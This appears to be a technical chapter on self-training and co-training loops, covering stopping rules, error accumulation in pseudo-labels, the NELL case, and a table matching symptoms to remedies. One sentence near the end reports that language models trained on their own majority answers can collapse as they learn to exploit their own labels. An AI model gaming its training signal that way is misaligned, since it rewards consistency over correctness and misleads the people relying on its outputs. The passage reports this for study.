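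Rebbapragada and Wagstaff tested whether a person should label the examples that classifiers are uncertain about or the ones they are confident about. The classifiers had to detect pulses from a pulsar, a star that emits radio waves in regular pulses, using recordings from four telescopes as separate views. When the selected examples had true labels, logistic regression learned faster from uncertain examples than from confident ones. The choice made no difference for two other learners.

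Checking only uncertain examples misses mistakes that both learners make confidently, so some confident labels have to be checked too. A reviewer can use a random sample of these labels to estimate their noise rate and find groups of similar mistakes. Removing or relabelling the whole of such a group does more good than correcting only the sampled examples.

Corrections can come from other learners as well as from people. Rebbapragada and Wagstaff also had the other learners vote on each selected example, and left it unlabelled unless the vote was unanimous. This produced the most accurate labels and classifiers for the three types of learner that ordinary co-training had served worst. It also cut the training set of one of them from 1,002 examples to 446. With nine learners, unanimity was rarer and a simple majority worked better.

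### Early dips and lasting declines

A fall in label accuracy isn't always a reason to stop. Rebbapragada and Wagstaff ran ordinary co-training for 500 rounds, starting with only two clean labels, and tracked the share of correct labels in the training set.

| Learner | What happened to the labels | Share correct at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | sharp early dip, then recovery | about 98% |
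| Support vector machine | sharp early dip, then recovery | about 94% |
| Logistic regression | steep early fall, then recovery | about 92% |
| Nearest neighbour | steady fall | about 82% |

Stopping at the first drop would have ended all four runs, including the three that later improved. Only the nearest-neighbour run should have been stopped, since its test accuracy fell from 90% to 78%. That method gives each new example the label of the most similar training example, so one wrong label spreads to every new example closest to it. The other methods fit a model to many examples at once, so correct labels can outweigh scattered wrong ones.

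### Stopping when disagreement settles

Wang and Zhou proposed a stopping rule in 2007 that needs no clean labels. Their theory suggests stopping when the learners disagree less often than either is wrong and the pseudo-labels have passed the copying threshold. Since the error rates are unknown, they instead stopped the loop when disagreement changed by less than 0.001 over three consecutive rounds.

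They tested it in 21 settings and also let every loop run on to a fixed last round. The table shows six of these settings, with the two learners' error rates and then their disagreement.

| Data set | Clean labels | e1, e2, d at the start | Rule's stopping round | e1, e2, d at that round | e1, e2, d in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course pages, two views | 24 | 0.127, 0.155, 0.177 | 20 of 60 | 0.124, 0.121, 0.166 | 0.113, 0.122, 0.143 |
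| Web advertisements, two views | 28 | 0.114, 0.100, 0.046 | 15 of 25 | 0.086, 0.075, 0.038 | 0.079, 0.068, 0.032 |
| Course page text, two algorithms | 12 | 0.137, 0.139, 0.018 | 11 of 50 | 0.127, 0.126, 0.043 | 0.123, 0.118, 0.026 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 0.173, 0.168, 0.060 | 32 of 50 | 0.130, 0.129, 0.026 | 0.130, 0.134, 0.027 |
| Chess endgames | 130 | 0.087, 0.182, 0.172 | 50 of 50 | 0.090, 0.128, 0.079 | 0.090, 0.128, 0.079 |
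| Tic-tac-toe | 40 | 0.355, 0.392, 0.181 | 39 of 50 | 0.353, 0.403, 0.102 | 0.359, 0.396, 0.093 |

The stopping rule saves computation but loses a little accuracy. In 4 of the 21 settings, including all three on chess endgames, the rule's stopping round was the last round. In 11 of the other 17, both learners kept improving after the rule would have stopped them, though never by more than 1.1 percentage points. The full results therefore only partly support Wang and Zhou's conclusion that further rounds couldn't improve the learners.

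The stopping rule can also stop the loop for the wrong reason. On the course page text, it stopped the loop in round 11, when disagreement was higher than at the start or the end. A curve that rises and then falls is briefly flat at its peak, so the rule may have been triggered by the peak rather than by a plateau.

The threshold has to suit the amount of data. The course data left 788 pages for training, so one page changes the disagreement by about 0.0013. In a single run, the rule would therefore fire only if the number of disagreements didn't change at all. With 10,000 unlabelled examples, it would still fire if that number changed by up to nine.

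### Why stable disagreement isn't evidence of accuracy

On the chess endgames, the weaker learner's error fell from 0.182 to 0.128, while the stronger learner's rose from 0.087 to 0.090. That rise is small enough to be noise, but the stronger learner clearly gained nothing from 50 rounds, so anyone who needed only one classifier could have kept its first version. The disagreement rate d more than halved. By the identity d = e1 + e2 − 2s, where e1 and e2 are the learners' error rates, the shared error s rose from about 0.049 to 0.070. The share of the stronger learner's mistakes that the weaker one also made rose from 56% to 77%.

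When disagreement between the learners levels off, most of the labels each one receives are either labels it would have assigned anyway or labels it can't predict from its features, so retraining changes little. Wang and Zhou's convergence theorem describes this leveling off but doesn't bound the error rate at which it happens.

Two learners' error rates can rise while their disagreement rate stays the same. If each is wrong on 10% of examples, including 4% that both get wrong, they disagree on 12%. If both error rates rise to 14% and the shared error rises to 8%, they still disagree on 12%.

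Loops with one learner reach plateaus too. *SemiSAM-O1* (2026) describes a system that outlines the left atrium of the heart in three-dimensional scans, starting from one scan outlined by a person. The pseudo-labels' Dice score, which is 100 when two outlines overlap completely, was 47.3 at first, 73.5 after one round and 76.7 after two, then stayed between 76.4 and 76.7 through round eight. On the test scans, the loop reached about 77, while a model trained on true outlines scored 88.2.

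From the third round on, the models got the same regions of the test scans wrong. Each round trained a new model from scratch, so the pseudo-labels, not the weights, must have carried the mistakes forward. Resetting the model is therefore not enough to correct a mistake if the wrong pseudo-labels remain.

Outside information had raised the plateau. Between rounds, the system replaced the outlines of the most uncertain scans with a vote among similar scans, using a separate model trained on other medical images to judge similarity. Without this step, the loop was just as stable as the one at 77, but its test score stayed at about 45 to 46 in every round.

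### A loop that ran for 67 days

NELL, the program that misclassified browser cookies as baked goods, is a rare case of a long run with published accuracy checks along the way. *Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) describes a run of 66 rounds over 67 days. NELL started with 10 to 15 examples for each of 123 categories and 55 relations, and accepted 242,453 facts. People then judged whether 100 randomly chosen facts from each third of the run were correct. The last column of the table is calculated from the other two.

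| Rounds | Facts accepted | Share of them correct | Share of all facts so far that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–22 | 88,502 | 90% | 90% |
| 23–44 | 77,835 | 71% | 81% |
| 45–66 | 76,116 | 57% | 74% |

The number of facts accepted barely changed, so the program's output gave no sign of trouble. The overall figure of 74% also understates how bad the latest facts were, because about half of all the wrong facts entered in the last third of the run.

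Carlson and colleagues had expected errors to accumulate and built in constraints to limit this. NELL rejected a noun phrase for one category if it already belonged to an incompatible one, so a city couldn't also become a person. The members of one category served as negative examples for the others. For each relation, NELL accepted only pairs of the right types, such as an athlete and a team for "plays for". It also combined four components that found facts in different ways, and accepted a fact if one component gave it a probability above 0.9 or several proposed it.

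The last safeguard requires components that make different mistakes. After NELL accepted "cookies" as a baked good, its sentence-pattern component learned the pattern "X are enabled in" and used it to propose "persistent cookies". Its word-form component gave a high probability to any phrase ending in "cookies". NELL accepted "persistent cookies" because both components supported it and no constraint ruled it out. Both components had relied on the same earlier fact.

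The probabilities could be misleading in the same way. The sentence-reading component gave a candidate the probability 1 − 0.5^c, where c was the number of patterns that matched the candidate. Four patterns give 0.94, enough for NELL to accept a fact with no other support. The formula treats the patterns as independent evidence even if NELL learned all four from one mistake. NELL never withdrew an accepted fact, so such mistakes stayed in the training data.

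The decline varied by category. In samples of 25 facts per period, vertebrates were 96% to 100% correct throughout, while card games fell from 40% correct to 20%, then 0%. Web spam about casinos had filled the card games category with phrases such as "deposit casino bonuses free online list". The number of card games accepted jumped from 552 in the second period to 2,472 in the third, so monitoring counts by category would have triggered an alarm. But the number of scientists also jumped, from 1 to 404, and all the sampled entries for scientists in that period were correct. A sudden increase is therefore a reason to check 25 examples before stopping the loop.

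Carlson and colleagues attribute the overall decline to the easiest facts coming first and to mistakes leading to further mistakes. These causes call for different responses, and a practitioner can tell them apart by running an early version of the classifier on the latest examples. If it does as badly as the current version, the remaining examples are harder, but if it does better, the loop has damaged the classifier.

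People had very little influence on this run, spending only a few minutes after every ten rounds reviewing inference rules, 92% of which they accepted. Carlson and colleagues suggest asking people to review patterns as well. Rejecting the pattern "X are enabled in" takes seconds and blocks every phrase that it would wrongly label as a baked good.

### Training too long within a round

How long a student trains in each round also affects how many wrong labels it learns. Neural networks tend to memorise exceptions late in training, so a short round can end before the student learns scattered mistakes.

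In *Iterative Self-Learning for Expressive Text-to-Speech Synthesis*, Sanders, Henter and colleagues (2026) compared 3, 10 and 50 epochs per round of self-training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. Their model produces speech with a chosen emotion or with emphasis on chosen words. In each round, it labelled recordings by finding the label that best explained each one, then continued training on the clean labels and its own labels together. They scored the pseudo-labels with F1, which combines the share of labels that are right with the share of true cases found and has a maximum of 1.

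When 1% of the data had clean emphasis labels and each round lasted 50 epochs, F1 fell from about 0.45 to 0.24. For emotion, 50 epochs per round produced worse labels than the first model, regardless of the number of clean labels. Shorter rounds were much more stable. Ten epochs gave the most consistent results, although three sometimes did better in late rounds. After any given number of rounds, the 50-epoch model had also trained for far more epochs in total, which may explain part of the damage.

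The loop helped only when the amount of clean labels was within a certain range. On the emotion task, 50 labelled recordings were too few to produce any improvement. With clean labels for 1% of the recordings, F1 rose from about 0.33 to 0.40. With 20%, the loop no longer helped on either task.

The choice of measurement also mattered. Sanders and colleagues cite earlier work in which a speech model trained on random emphasis labels could not control emphasis, yet listeners rated its quality almost as highly as that of a model trained on pseudo-labels. Monitoring only speech quality would not have revealed that the random labels were worthless.

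### Going back to the best round

A practitioner can pick the best round after the loop has finished, provided the labels from every round are saved. Sanders and colleagues let the loop run, picked the round whose labels were most accurate on held-out data, and trained a new model from scratch on that round's labels. Listeners preferred its speech to that of a model trained on the first round of pseudo-labels in three of four comparisons, and the fourth was a tie. The reported accuracy should be measured on a different set of clean labels, because picking the highest of many scores on one set favors rounds that scored well partly by chance.

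*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* shows why a best round can exist. In its simplest case of linear regression, the true values depend on one direction in the data, with variance v along it and 1 in every other direction. Let r² be the squared size of the true coefficients, and τ the number of features per example minus 1. After i rounds, the systematic error is

r²v · [1 − (v/(v + τ))^(i+1)]².

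It grows because every refit loses a little of the true signal. The random error shrinks by a factor of about 1 + τ per round at first. With v = 25, r² = 1, τ = 1 and a noise variance of 4 in the original labels, the formulas give these errors:

| Round | Systematic error | Random error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
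| 4 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |

Stopping one round late barely raises the error here, while stopping seven rounds late nearly triples it. The paper also gives a way to estimate the best round to stop at from the training data alone, and proves that it works for large samples. The proof assumes that the noise in the original labels is random and that each round uses fresh examples, so it doesn't cover a first teacher whose mistakes follow a pattern.

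For language models that train on their own majority answers, another remedy is to stop updating the labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that with such training, performance can improve at first and then collapse as the model learns to exploit its own labels. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) describes an experiment that used only the original model's majority answers as labels. Training became much more stable, and performance was about as good as with updated labels. Fixed labels keep the original model's mistakes, but a wrong answer that becomes more common during training can no longer become a label.

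### Matching symptoms to actions

Most of these actions depend on having saved the classifiers and pseudo-labels from earlier rounds.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy and disagreement both keep falling | The learners are copying each other's mistakes | Return to the best round, delete later pseudo-labels, and add clean labels where both learners are wrong |
| Disagreement is steady and held-out accuracy is steady but too low | The loop has stalled | Stop, then add clean labels, a different learner or an outside check |
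| New pseudo-labels get worse, and an early classifier does no better on them | The easy examples have run out | Stop adding labels, or have people label the hard examples |
| New pseudo-labels get worse, and an early classifier does better on them | Mistakes are spreading | Restore the early classifier and relabel |
| One class grows much faster than its known share | Wrong labels may be filling that class | Pause the class and check about 25 of its new labels |
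| Label accuracy dips in the first few rounds | The first classifiers are weak | Add clean labels if possible, and wait for several more rounds before stopping |
| Pseudo-labels get worse when rounds are longer | The student is memorising wrong labels | Train for fewer epochs per round, and retrain from scratch on the best round's labels |
| A model's answers grow more consistent while held-out accuracy falls | Training rewards agreement whether or not it is right | Fix the labels from an earlier model, or check answers with an outside tool |
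| The loop brings no gain from the start | There are too few clean labels to begin with, or enough already | Compare with training on the clean labels alone, then label more examples or drop the loop |
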